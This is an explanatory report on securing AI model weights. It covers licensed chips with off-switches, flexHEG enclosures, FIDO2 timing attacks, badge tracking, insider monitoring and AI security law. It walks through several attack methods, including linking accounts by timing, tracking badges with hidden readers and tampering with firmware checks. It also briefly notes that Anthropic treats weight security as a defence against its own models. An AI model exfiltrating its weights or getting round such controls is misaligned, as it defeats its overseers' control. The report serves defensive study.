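The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, so a chip that a thief unplugs and takes away won't work. Petrie chose a design that stops by default because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip in an unknown, shielded building with no internet connection.

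As with a login challenge, an owner can replay an old licence only if a nonce repeats. Petrie estimates that there would be 36 trillion earlier licences, although the inputs he lists give about 3.7 trillion. With 36 trillion, the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵. This assumes the nonces are truly random, so an attacker might try to interfere with the random number generator. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness and including some blocks that use a counter instead.

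A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand copies would take 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100.

Petrie wants tamper protection to stop a secret project with $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Unlocking a handful of chips in a laboratory therefore wouldn't defeat the system. He considers stopping a state that tampers openly a more ambitious goal.

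The defence relies on the large number of blocks. Suppose an attacker can disable any one block without damaging the chip 99.9 percent of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of disabling all 10,000 without damage is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. The main design also has no secret on the chip for an attacker to extract, since the public key can't be used for signing. In this respect it is stronger than attestation, which fails when one key leaks.

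But the blocks don't fail independently if they share a flaw. An attacker who could forge signatures would defeat all of them at once. The main design uses ECDSA, the signature scheme that the NSA's December warning has put in doubt on at least some curves. Petrie, writing before that warning, recommends mixing blocks with different algorithms, including some that resist quantum computers and some that use no cryptography.

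A block of the last kind would share 10,000 secret bits with the issuer. Each licence would have to contain 50 of them, chosen by the nonce. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know up to half the bits and could expect to know 25 of the next 50. The other 25 would have 2²⁵ possible combinations, and trying them all at one guess a second would take a little over a year.

### What Petrie has not tested

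Petrie reports no prototype, simulation or attack test. The size estimates are based on circuits published by others, and the claims of tamper resistance rest on arguments about what would be difficult for an attacker. Nobody has shown that thousands of blocks can fit into a real accelerator without slowing it down. Petrie acknowledges that the blocks could complicate the chip's layout and that a faulty one could stop a legitimate owner from using the chip.

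Licensing could also make it harder to prevent the theft of model weights. Petrie estimates that each chip would send about 10 kB of nonces per request. For 100,000 chips that is 1 GB, which would take more than two hours to send over a 1 Mbit/s connection. Nonces are meant to look random, as encrypted data does, so a guard inspecting the traffic couldn't easily tell a licence request from a piece of a stolen model. Petrie notes this concern for data centres cut off from outside networks.

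A licence in this design also doesn't restrict what the chip computes. A licensed chip could run stolen weights, and so could any chip already in use. Petrie leaves licences for particular models or tasks to future work.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) would let a chip enforce agreed rules, such as a limit on the total computation used for training. Petrie and Aarne divide the system into two parts. A guarantee processor monitors the accelerator's activity and checks it against the rules, and a secure enclosure protects the processor and accelerator from tampering.

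The guarantee processor could issue a signed certificate showing that a developer has followed the rules, without revealing the model. It could also block work that breaks the rules. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, perhaps because it replaces the network card. An attacker then can't bypass it without cutting the accelerator off from the other accelerators it needs for a large training run.

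| | Embedded off-switch | flexHEG |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for running | A recent licence | Compliance with rules that approved parties can update |
| Where the check happens | In thousands of blocks inside the chip | In a dedicated processor |
| Main defence against tampering | The number of blocks | A sealed enclosure |
| Use with existing chips | No | Possibly, by adding parts or changing firmware |
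| Built so far | No reported prototype | A prototype that measures power use |

A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it, which is enough if they visit regularly and the owner fears being caught. If the owner is willing to break the rules openly, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator when tampered with, before the owner gets through.

Enclosures that respond to tampering already protect small cryptographic devices. Petrie and Aarne counted four on sale with the highest US government rating, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. None had been publicly broken, but it is unclear how well they would hold up against an attack by a state. They also handle far less heat than is produced by an AI accelerator, which draws hundreds of watts.

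*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that most hardware security protects an owner's secrets from outsiders, whereas the attacker on a chip that needs permission to work may be its owner, with years of unsupervised access. The paper lists several ways the chip's enclosure could respond to tampering, such as deleting the key the chip needs to start or destroying the chip with heat or acid.

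False alarms matter when the response is this drastic. If each enclosure gave a false alarm only once a century, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would still have about 1,000 a year. A sealed enclosure also prevents technicians from replacing failed parts. A developer could accept these problems more easily if an alarm only deleted a key that the developer could restore after an inspection, but an attacker could then try to deceive the inspectors.

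Timing is the other difficulty. Petrie and Aarne want flexHEG ready by 2027, before companies finish building the largest data centres. They estimate that designing it into every leading accelerator would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the transition would end between autumn 2030 and late 2034.

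Updating the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, would be much quicker than designing new hardware. A manufacturer could in principle use an update to make existing accelerators require occasional permission to keep running. But an attacker with physical access to a chip may be able to disturb its power supply while it checks the firmware's signature, and load an altered version that needs no permission.

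Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, sees hardware checks as a way to let poorer countries download and run open-weight models with safeguards, instead of restricting who can have them. He notes that people already run smaller models on ordinary consumer machines, which lack these checks. Chip controls can therefore affect only models that need large numbers of specialised chips. Gomes argues that hardware controls would have to be combined with software safeguards, institutions and legal liability.

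### Purpose-built modules and data centres

A secure weight module would be hardware designed from the start to protect weights. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 experts to rank ways of improving AI security. A tamper-proof weight module came eighth in importance, behind confidential computing in fourth place. Neither was among the top six for cost-effectiveness. (Three of the authors work for Irregular, which wrote the paper on confidential inference with Anthropic.)

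Gekker and colleagues define the module only as specialised, tamper-resistant hardware that guards weights against theft or misuse. If it just stored the weights, it would have to release them to accelerators outside it, where they could again be stolen or misused. A useful module would probably contain the accelerators too. Like any sealed enclosure, it would then be hard to cool and repair, and the next model might not fit in it.

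A more rigid idea is to build the weights into the chip's circuits. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the AI safety research organisation MIRI, considers chips that could run only specific models. MIRI compares this to limiting a robot's strength instead of training it to be gentle. Such a chip could not train a model or run a different one, but the developer would have to manufacture new chips for each new version of its model.

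RAND's proposed data centre for secure inference (running a finished model) applies the same trade-off to a whole building. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. An attacker who sends malicious data in through a diode can't use the same line to bring weights out. But the service still needs an outward route for its answers, and a thief could try to hide weights in that traffic.

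RAND wants to use formal methods to prove mathematically that the designs of its most critical components meet their specifications. This is feasible only for simple components, so RAND keeps features to a minimum. A developer that updates its software every week would struggle to accept the site's fixed software, but an emergency service that needs one dependable model might not mind. RAND recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step.

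| Gate | Status | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weight key released after attestation | Products on sale | Physical attacks; dependence on the CPU |
| Accelerator that doesn't depend on the CPU for protection | Research design | Chipmakers would have to adopt it |
| flexHEG | Partial prototype, based on power measurements | Heat, repairs and false alarms |
| Licensing through firmware | Proposal | Tampering with the signature check |
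| Embedded off-switch | Design on paper | Years until new chips replace old ones |
| Secure weight module | Research priority | Probably repairs and upgrades |
| Secure inference data centre | Proposal using existing technology | Connectivity, software changes and access |

### Who holds the licence key?

The main objection to licensed chips is that they move the risk to whoever issues the licences. A thief who obtained the signing key could approve any chip indefinitely, and someone who destroyed every copy of the key would permanently disable all the chips that depend on it. Petrie lists both dangers and offers several replies.

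One way to limit the damage from a stolen key is to require signatures from several independent parties, each with its key in a hardware security module, so that one stolen key can't unlock any chips. Another is to use different keys for different batches of chips. If a million chips are divided into 20 equal batches, one stolen key unlocks 50,000 of them. Separate keys help much less if the same people keep all 20 in the same building.

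Each licence also works only once, for one block, and expires. These limits contain the damage if an attacker tricks the issuer into approving a set of requests, but they don't protect against theft of the key, because the thief can issue new licences whenever the old ones expire.

Recovering from a theft of the private signing key would be hard. Petrie's design builds the matching public key permanently into the chip so that nobody can change it. That includes the key's owner, so after a theft, chips in the affected batch would accept the thief's licences for as long as they worked. A replaceable public key would solve this, but attackers would then target whoever could replace it.

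Backups involve a similar conflict. Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted copies of the signing key in different places in case some are destroyed, whereas RAND's SL5 benchmark bars backup routes for recovering keys. Each may be right for its own case, because the theft of weights can't be undone, while losing a licence key could stop a country's AI industry.

Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't stop a data centre, with satellite links or couriers as a fallback. But an owner who starts breaking the rules could keep computing until the licence expires.

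With attested key release, an administrator who can add a machine or new software to the approved lists can obtain the weights without stealing the key. The company should therefore require two people to approve each change to those lists, as well as each decryption.

Even an honest key holder would have a lot of power. O'Gara and colleagues warn that giving regulators too much control over chips could restrict legitimate business and personal freedom. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it acted through the company that ran them. A government with the only licence key could itself shut down chips that other companies or countries had bought.

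Sharing the key among countries reduces the power that comes with holding it but doesn't remove that power. If five countries each hold one share and all five must sign, no group of four can secretly unlock chips, but any single country can stop every chip by refusing. If any two signatures are enough, four countries would have to refuse together to stop the chips, but two allies could license whatever they liked. If three signatures are required, any three countries can approve and any three can block. With five countries, the number needed to approve and the number needed to block add up to six, so making one harder makes the other easier.

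## What do keys and badges reveal about the people who carry them?

Keys and badges create records of people, while a chip's licence requests create records of a machine. When someone signs in to a website with a security key, the website's operator learns only that the same key has been used again. An employer learns much more because it keeps the logs and knows who carries each key and badge. A stranger with a radio reader may be able to recognise a badge without access to the system it belongs to.

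### Why two websites can't compare keys

FIDO2 makes a new key pair for each account because a single pair used everywhere would identify the user across sites, like a national identity number. W3C presents privacy between sites as a property of the standard. Sites can still match a user's accounts by email address, payment card or internet address, so the user isn't anonymous, but the key doesn't make this easier.

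A unique attestation certificate in every device would undo this protection, so manufacturers share one certificate across a batch. The *Security and Privacy Self‐Review* of WebAuthn cites FIDO Alliance guidance that recommends batches of at least 100,000 devices.

Knowing a key's batch still narrows the search for its owner a little. Suppose ten million keys are in use, divided into 100 equal batches, and an investigator suspects 2,000 people of owning an anonymous account. Comparing the batch of the account's key with the batches of the suspects' keys would cut the list to about 20. But the investigator would need attestations from the account's key and the suspects' keys, and many sites never request one. A company that orders thousands of keys at once may also receive them all from one batch, which could reveal the employer without identifying the employee.

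### Enterprise attestation

Ordinary attestation shows an employer the model of an employee's key, but not whether the company issued that key.

Enterprise attestation lets a key send information that identifies the individual device. Draft wording quoted by Waite in a W3C discussion describes an optional serial value that is unique to each device of a given model and survives a factory reset. Bradley explained in the same forum that a service could check whether the serial belongs to a key assigned to a particular user. The security company HID sells the feature to employers as a source of "governance, traceability and control", according to SecurityInfoWatch's *HID Introduces Enterprise Attestation to Strengthen Passkey Device Trust*.

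The *Self‐Review* acknowledges that the information may identify a person and that services could share it with one another. CTAP limits which services can get it. Either the manufacturer loads a list of permitted domains into the key, or the company sets a policy on the computers it manages. So if an employee uses a work key for personal email, the email provider should not receive the key's serial number. Using a separate key for private accounts is safer, because it doesn't depend on the employer's settings.

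### A timing attack on two keys

*How Not to Handle Keys* (Kepkowski, Hanzlik and colleagues, 2022) found that two of eight hardware keys let websites link accounts. The leak came from the credential ID, which on many keys contains the account's encrypted private key.

When a site sends a credential ID, the key checks whether it made the ID and whether the ID belongs to that site. Both vulnerable keys took a different amount of time to reject an ID made by another device than to reject one they had made for another site. The difference was about 10 milliseconds on one key and 2 milliseconds on the other.

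Suppose a researcher has a pseudonymous account on a forum and an account in her own name at a shop. If the shop obtains the forum's credential IDs, it can test whether she owns the pseudonym:

1. When she logs in, the shop adds the pseudonym's credential ID to the list it sends.
2. Her browser asks the key about each ID on the list. It does this silently, before she touches the key.
3. The shop measures how long the login takes. If the time fits an ID that her key made for another site, the two accounts share a key.

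When Kepkowski reported the flaw in *FIDO2/WebAuthn privacy leak through a timing attack using silent authentications*, a Mozilla engineer objected that a person may take several seconds to touch the key, which would hide a difference of 10 milliseconds. Kepkowski replied that the site could repeat the same ID hundreds of times to increase the difference. With 500 IDs, the difference on one product, the HyperFIDO Titanium Pro, was about seven seconds.

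Manufacturers generally couldn't update keys they had already sold, so the practical remedy was to change the browsers. Firefox now limits the length of the list, and Mozilla expected the change to affect only sites that send 20 or more IDs for one account. At 14 milliseconds each, 20 IDs add up to a difference of 0.28 seconds. If touch times vary by about two seconds, the shop would have to average about 200 logins to detect that difference reliably. Chromium's developers had already made a fix, and Kepkowski noted that YubiKeys were not vulnerable.

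*Privacy and Security of FIDO2 Revisited* (Barbosa, Boldyreva and colleagues, 2025) examines the exchange between computer and key, which earlier privacy proofs had left out, and identifies one theoretical leak in the cryptography of that exchange. The computer and the key each contribute a temporary number to set up encryption, and a key that stays plugged in may reuse its number. Somebody who watches the connection while the user registers several accounts could use the repeated number to link those accounts. The researchers propose a fresh number each time, but they don't consider the practical attacks a significant concern.

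Someone who steals a key and can unlock it could test whether it holds the credential for a particular account. An employer or the police could use the same test on a seized key to confirm a suspicion about who is behind a pseudonym. A PIN makes the test harder, unless the attacker can make the owner reveal it.

### Named users in OpenAI's programme

Separate key pairs give members of OpenAI's cyber access programme little privacy from OpenAI, because the identity check that Biometric Update describes lets OpenAI connect a member's requests to a verified name. The key pairs protect only the privacy of members' other accounts, which OpenAI can't find by using the key.

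The security case for identifying members by name is strong. A model that completes most requests for advanced attack techniques could do serious damage, and a developer that knows who sent a request can investigate and exclude that person. But a researcher who studies a government's spyware may not want any company to hold a record of the work under her name, because a court could order the company to hand over the record or a thief could steal it.

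Cryptographers have designed anonymous credentials, which let a user prove they have been vetted without showing who they are. OpenAI doesn't appear to offer them. Such credentials would protect the researcher but make it harder to find out who had misused the model.

### Joining an employer's records

A door log is fairly dull on its own. It becomes revealing when an employer joins it to computer logins and location data, as in this invented day:

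| Time | Source | Record | What the employer could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:52 | Door | Employee A enters the lobby | When A starts work |
| 09:05 | Workstation | A logs in on the fourth floor | Where A sits |
| 12:40 | Work phone | A is at a law firm | A may be taking legal advice |
| 15:10 | File server | A opens a safety report from another team | A is interested in the report |
| 18:03 | Door | A and five others enter one room within three minutes | Who meets A after hours |

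The employer might conclude that A is preparing to steal research, report a danger to the authorities or organise a union, but A could equally be buying a flat and going to a book club.

Combining access logs can reveal fraud that no single log would show. If an employee's badge opens a door in California while the same person's laptop connects from China, someone else has either the badge or the laptop. If Google had automatically compared badge scans with laptop locations, it might have noticed sooner that a colleague was allegedly scanning Linwei Ding's badge. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* calls for continuous monitoring of systems for unauthorised access to data.

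Because thieves are rare, even a fairly accurate monitoring system will mostly flag honest people. Suppose three of a company's 3,000 employees are stealing from it, and in a year its monitoring flags 80 percent of thieves and 1 percent of honest staff. It would flag two or three thieves and about 30 honest people, so more than nine in ten of the people flagged would be innocent.

### Monitoring under the draft SL5 Standard

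At the lowest two sensitivity levels, Thiergart and colleagues ask for periodic criminal checks and account audits, and staff sign an acknowledgment that the company monitors them. At the highest level, the company intensively monitors what people do on the most restricted systems. It also logs everything an escorted visitor does in a Red Zone. The draft leaves the monitoring techniques, the thresholds for action and the differences between countries' laws to a separate document.

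The draft calls for the information security, physical security, personnel, legal and human resources teams to work together on insider threats. If they see signs of risk, they can suspend an employee's access. NIST's commentary, which the draft reprints, recommends using personnel records because some insider crimes follow a pattern of discontent and conflict with colleagues. It adds that using these records could raise significant privacy concerns, and that lawyers should help keep the monitoring legal.

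A company would also expect to see discontent and conflict in an employee who keeps warning that a model is unsafe. A whistleblower's computer activity can look like a thief's too, since both may open and copy documents outside their usual work. If monitoring leads to automatic suspension, the company could cut off a whistleblower before anyone has considered the complaint. Having someone outside the employee's management chain review each suspension would reduce this danger, though it would delay the response to a real theft.

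### What the law allows

No general federal law in the United States stops a private employer from logging its own doors and computers. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts intercepting messages, but it has exceptions for consent and for some business purposes, and most employers ask staff to accept monitoring when they join. Some states add their own rules. New York requires written notice before an employer monitors email, calls or internet use. California's privacy law gives employees of larger companies a right to know what data their employer collects and to request a copy. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints.

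The rules on fingerprints matter to AI companies such as OpenAI, which uses fingerprint scanners to control entry to its offices, according to a Financial Times report summarised in McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*.

European Union law starts from the opposite presumption. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer needs a legal basis for monitoring, must tell staff about it, and may collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose. Consent is rarely a sufficient basis, because an employee can't easily refuse. Fingerprints used to identify people get extra protection, and an employer must assess high-risk monitoring in writing before it begins. In Germany, a company with a works council (an elected body representing staff) must get the council's agreement before installing technology that can monitor behaviour or performance.

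A door log kept for security would usually satisfy these rules, but using it to measure how long people spend at lunch probably would not, since that is a new purpose. The most intensive monitoring in the draft SL5 Standard would be easiest to justify for the few people who can access the weights. Combining that monitoring with personnel records is riskier. In 2020, Hamburg's data protection authority fined the clothing company H&M €35.3 million after managers kept detailed notes on employees' illnesses, families and religious beliefs.

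### Whistleblowers and organisers

Logs can identify the source of a leak by elimination. Suppose a newspaper prints a photograph of a document on an office screen. Sixty employees had opened the document, 20 of them were in the building that evening, and four of those were logged in when someone took the photograph. The company has narrowed the suspects to four without reading any messages. It would find a spy the same way, so no technical restriction can stop it from using logs to find a newspaper's source without also stopping it from using them to find spies.

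Legal protection for whistleblowers is uneven. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects certain employees of large frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, and requires those companies to provide an anonymous internal channel. But if staff must log in on a work computer with their own security key to reach the channel, whoever controls the logs may be able to identify them. The company could put the channel on an outside site that needs no staff login. The EU's whistleblower directive requires confidentiality and bans retaliation, but it can't stop an employer from using its own records to identify a whistleblower.

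Union organisers have older protections under US labour law, which covers most non-managerial employees who act together over pay and conditions and generally bars employers from spying on that activity. In December 2020, the National Labor Relations Board issued a complaint alleging that Google had unlawfully monitored employees who were organising. Google said it had acted lawfully. The case didn't depend on badge data, and there seems to be no published case of an AI developer using door logs against organisers or whistleblowers. The effect on people who decide not to speak is even harder to observe.

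A company can reduce these risks without giving up its logs. It can delete routine door records after a few months, record every search, and require two people to approve a search for a named employee, so that a manager with a grudge can't act alone. But deleting records also destroys old evidence. Google found Ding's earliest uploads 19 months after he allegedly made them, and a company that deletes door records after three months couldn't have checked where he was at the time.

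### Reading a badge from outside

Even a badge that nobody can clone may be easy to recognise, because many cards send a fixed serial number to any reader before the cryptographic exchange begins.

Suppose someone hides one reader under a café counter beside an AI company's office and another in the entry panel of an apartment block:

1. Over a month, the café reader records the serial numbers of 2,000 badges. One of them is 7F3A21C4, which usually appears at about 08:45.
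2. The apartment reader records 300 cards. 7F3A21C4 appears there on most weekdays at about 19:00.
3. The attacker compares the lists and finds the match.
4. A camera at the entrance, or a name on a letterbox, identifies the person.

The match is unlikely to be a coincidence. There are 2,000 × 300 = 600,000 pairs to compare and about 4.3 billion possible numbers of this length, so if the numbers are evenly spread, the chance of any accidental match is about 1 in 7,000. With older proximity cards that hold 24 bits of identifying data, the chance would be about 1 in 28, and the pattern of times would help rule out a coincidence.

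Randomised identifiers prevent this. DESFire cards have a setting that replaces the serial number with a new random one each time a reader powers the card. The café reader might receive 08D1407B and the apartment reader 084E92A6, with nothing to connect the two. The company's own door reader can still get the real number after it authenticates to the card. But a company with the cheap configuration, in which doors check only the serial number, can't use this setting because its readers would stop recognising the cards. Its employees can therefore still be tracked by their badges, which are also easy to copy.

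Both readers work only at short range. Even a large antenna can read such badges only from tens of centimetres away, so the attacker needs a place where people reliably hold their wallets or bags close to the antenna. A shielded sleeve blocks the signal altogether.

Bluetooth badges and phone-based passes can have a much longer range. A Bluetooth beacon is a transmitter that repeatedly broadcasts a short message that a receiver may pick up from tens of metres away. Some employers use beacons to locate staff inside a building. If the message contains a fixed identifier, somebody in a parked car could record everyone who walks past carrying a beacon.

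Most phones now broadcast a random Bluetooth address and change it regularly, often every 15 minutes or so. This prevents tracking only if any other identifying value in the broadcast changes at the same moment. In 2019, researchers at Boston University showed they could track some Windows and Apple devices through an address change because another identifying value stayed the same a little longer. A company that buys Bluetooth badges should check for the same flaw.

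There appears to be no public report of anyone tracking AI company staff through their badges. Following one person home is simpler than hiding two readers. Badge tracking would be more useful to an attacker seeking many employees' home addresses at once, but buying location data collected by phone apps might be easier.

### Does a badge make its holder a target?

Anyone across the street can read the company name on a badge without equipment. On Friday 21 November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a man allegedly threatened its employees. It told staff to hide their badges in public and avoid clothing with its logo, according to Hoodline's *Alleged Threat Sends OpenAI's Mission Bay HQ Into Lockdown* (2025). A member of OpenAI's security team told staff there was no sign of an active threat, according to a WIRED report quoted in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist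 Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. The episode is evidence that OpenAI considered visible badges a danger, but not that an attacker has ever chosen a victim by looking for one.

Leaving the company name off a badge has little downside. Somebody who finds a plain badge on a train doesn't know which building it opens, and the company can print a post office box on it for returns. Special colours for people with high clearance are a harder choice. They help colleagues notice a visitor who has lost an escort, but outside the building they would show a stranger which employees are worth approaching. Staff could leave those badges inside the secure area.

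A security key with a company's logo creates a similar risk. The logo helps a thief guess whose accounts the key opens, while a plain key gives no such clue.

The closest real evidence comes from cryptocurrency, whose owners also use small devices to guard something valuable. In 2020, thieves stole customer data from Ledger, which makes such devices, and the names and postal addresses of about 270,000 customers later appeared online. Criminals sent phishing messages to customers on the list and mailed altered devices to some of them. In January 2025, kidnappers in France abducted a co-founder of Ledger and demanded a ransom in cryptocurrency. He was a public figure, so they didn't need a customer list or a visible device to find him.

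The comparison with cryptocurrency owners fits weight custodians better than OpenAI account holders. A thief can move stolen cryptocurrency at once and nobody can reverse the transfer. A stolen copy of the weights can't be recalled either, but OpenAI can close a stolen account. The Ledger case also suggests that a list of credential holders may be more dangerous than the objects they carry. An attacker could use a list of Daybreak members or weight custodians to choose targets without going near an office.

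Foreign intelligence services can probably find AI engineers to recruit without a list of names or a badge, because many engineers publish their employer and speciality on professional networking sites. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in 2023 that Chinese spies had approached more than 20,000 people in the UK online. But public profiles don't usually show who can approve the decryption of a model, so a company has good reason to keep custodians' names confidential, even from most of its own staff.

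Hardware credentials may also lead determined attackers to threaten the person who holds the key when phishing no longer works. This concern rests mostly on argument, since no published case involves an AI developer, but it is a reason to require dual authorization, which would force an attacker to coerce two people at once. Some door systems also accept a duress PIN, which opens the door as usual and silently raises an alarm. FIDO2 has no standard equivalent, so a service can't distinguish a login made under threat from any other.

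## Who could require hardware gates, and what has been proposed?

AI developers mostly decide for themselves who needs a security key and how many people must approve access to the weights. The main laws on frontier AI require security in general terms. Anthropic says its defences are not designed to stop the most capable states.

### How secure are the developers now?

On 4 December 2026, two days after the NSA's warning about encryption, the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. A company at that level should be able to stop crime syndicates and insiders, but not a leading state. Daily Sabah said Reuters could not verify the report. In its Greek account of the story, newmoney points out that the assessments measure how well the companies would resist an attack. They don't show that anyone has stolen a model.

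The newspaper did not name its sources for the ratings, but one named expert agrees with them. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the two companies' security, as saying they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

A company described as "not fully at SL3" could lack one of the 262 controls in RAND's detailed version of the level, or a hundred of them. No official body certifies the levels, and the published accounts don't identify who carried out the assessments.

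Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers February to July and treats weight security as a defence against the company's own models as well as against thieves. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog, Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that can chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop such insiders and states.

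This fits the Financial Times report, because a company whose defences don't cover the more sophisticated insiders could fall just short of SL3.

Anthropic lists ten controls, including hardware security keys, two-person approval for access to weights, limits on outgoing data, and hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts. Several of the gates in the draft SL5 Standard therefore already exist in some form. But the public version of the report hides caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying them. If the caveats were spread at random, the chance that neither the security keys nor the two-person rule had one would be about 13 percent (4/10 × 3/9).

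Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder, partly because it keeps adding computing power from suppliers whose security varies. It also expects stricter checks on customers to make theft more attractive, because those checks close off other ways to obtain a model's abilities. A developer that tightens its login rules may therefore need to protect its weights better at the same time.

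Anthropic told the Financial Times that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the task required companies and governments to cooperate. OpenAI has separately said that it invests heavily in defences against states.

RAND thinks companies could put SL3's controls in place within six to twelve months, so a company that started when RAND published them in August 2026 could finish between February and August 2027. But RAND also said in May 2024 that a set of priority measures, including giving fewer people access to weights, was feasible within a year, and feasibility evidently doesn't guarantee adoption. Rosen says that defending against a state would require companies to isolate systems from outside networks and restrict employees further, which could slow their work on new models.

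### What the law says about weights

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but Article 55 applies to developers whether or not they sign.

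The code asks a company to state which attackers it intends to stop, and these must include outsiders who don't work for a state, and insiders. It then lists measures for weights the company has not published:

- The company keeps a register of every device and location that stores a copy.
- It encrypts stored weights and keeps the encryption keys in a protected chip.
- Only people and software that need the weights may reach them, and they must use multifactor authentication.
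- The company uses confidential computing where appropriate.
- Only staff who need to be in a data centre may enter, and the company regularly inspects the site for unauthorised people and devices.

The code thus covers three of the four hardware gates, but it doesn't require a security key. A password and a texted code would count as multifactor authentication, even though a fake login page can capture both. A signatory may also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The code sensibly exempts any model less capable than one the public can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

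American state laws rely on public disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for this security, so it requires hardware keys for everyone who handles weights only if the company's framework promises them. The state can penalise a company that breaks such a promise.

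SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and nobody was hurt, this provision would not require the company to tell the state.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 called for administrative, technical and physical protections to reduce the risk from sophisticated attackers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after she and legislators agreed on changes that brought it close to California's law.

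| Text | Hardware credentials | Physical access | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Not mentioned | Covers "physical infrastructure" in general terms | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Protected chips for encryption keys, but no security keys | Necessary staff only, with inspections | The EU's AI Office monitors companies that have signed |
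| California SB 53 | Left to the company's framework | Left to the company's framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Left to the company's framework | Left to the company's framework | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the AI Office can also demand documents, evaluate models and appoint outside experts. These powers matter when outsiders can't see the gate. California could read a company's promise to use two custodians, but it would normally need a complaint, a whistleblower or an investigation to find out whether the custodians exist.

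### Checking where a chip is

The US Chip Security Act covers chips rather than weights and is a response to smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had been smuggled into China in the previous year.

As introduced in Congress in May 2025, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Exporters would have to report credible information that a chip had moved to an undeclared place or user, or that somebody had tampered with it. The bill does not specify whether the mechanism should be hardware, firmware or software, and it orders a study of further mechanisms.

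One method resembles the distance check for badges. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it with a built-in private key, and the server measures the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so:

maximum distance = 200 km × (round trip in milliseconds) ÷ 2

Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore, and a server there gets a reply from one of them in 10 milliseconds. The chip is at most 1,000 km away if the signal travelled through fibre, or 1,500 km if it travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, so it can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply but can't make it seem closer.

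A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network can also cause one. The check also couldn't reliably distinguish Singapore from the data centres just across the Malaysian border. It depends on the private key staying inside the chip. A smuggler who extracted the key could leave a small computer in Singapore to answer the challenges while the chip worked in China. The 2025 attacks on attestation keys show why this possibility deserves attention, though they targeted server processors, not Nvidia's GPUs.

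Location checks would not address most of the weight-theft problem. The bill's requirement applies to exported chips, so it wouldn't cover those in a Texas data centre. A chip in its approved location can also still run stolen weights.

Nvidia has developed optional software that can estimate a chip's location, but it opposes compulsory controls that could disable chips. In August 2025, it argued that backdoors and kill switches would give hackers and hostile states a way in. Supporters can answer that location verification doesn't require a kill switch. Foreign buyers may still suspect that one will be added later, especially when the bill that would require location verification also orders a study of what else chips could do. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market.

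### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

The US government has already used export controls to restrict who may use a model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter ordering it to block "any foreign national", in the US or abroad, from using that model or Mythos 5. The letter, which RUSI quotes, also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

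The stated justification was that the models were emerging technologies essential to national security. RUSI also mentions a disagreement over a possible jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. A hardware key doesn't prevent jailbreaks, since a legitimate user with a valid key can still attempt one.

US export law already treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. The usual rule exempts permanent residents, but the order's phrase "any foreign national", read literally, includes them, so the order may have covered engineers who had lived in the United States for decades.

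Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, reports that they were unavailable for 18 days. Restricting employees' access would have been easier, because an employer knows who its staff are and can cancel a badge or a key.

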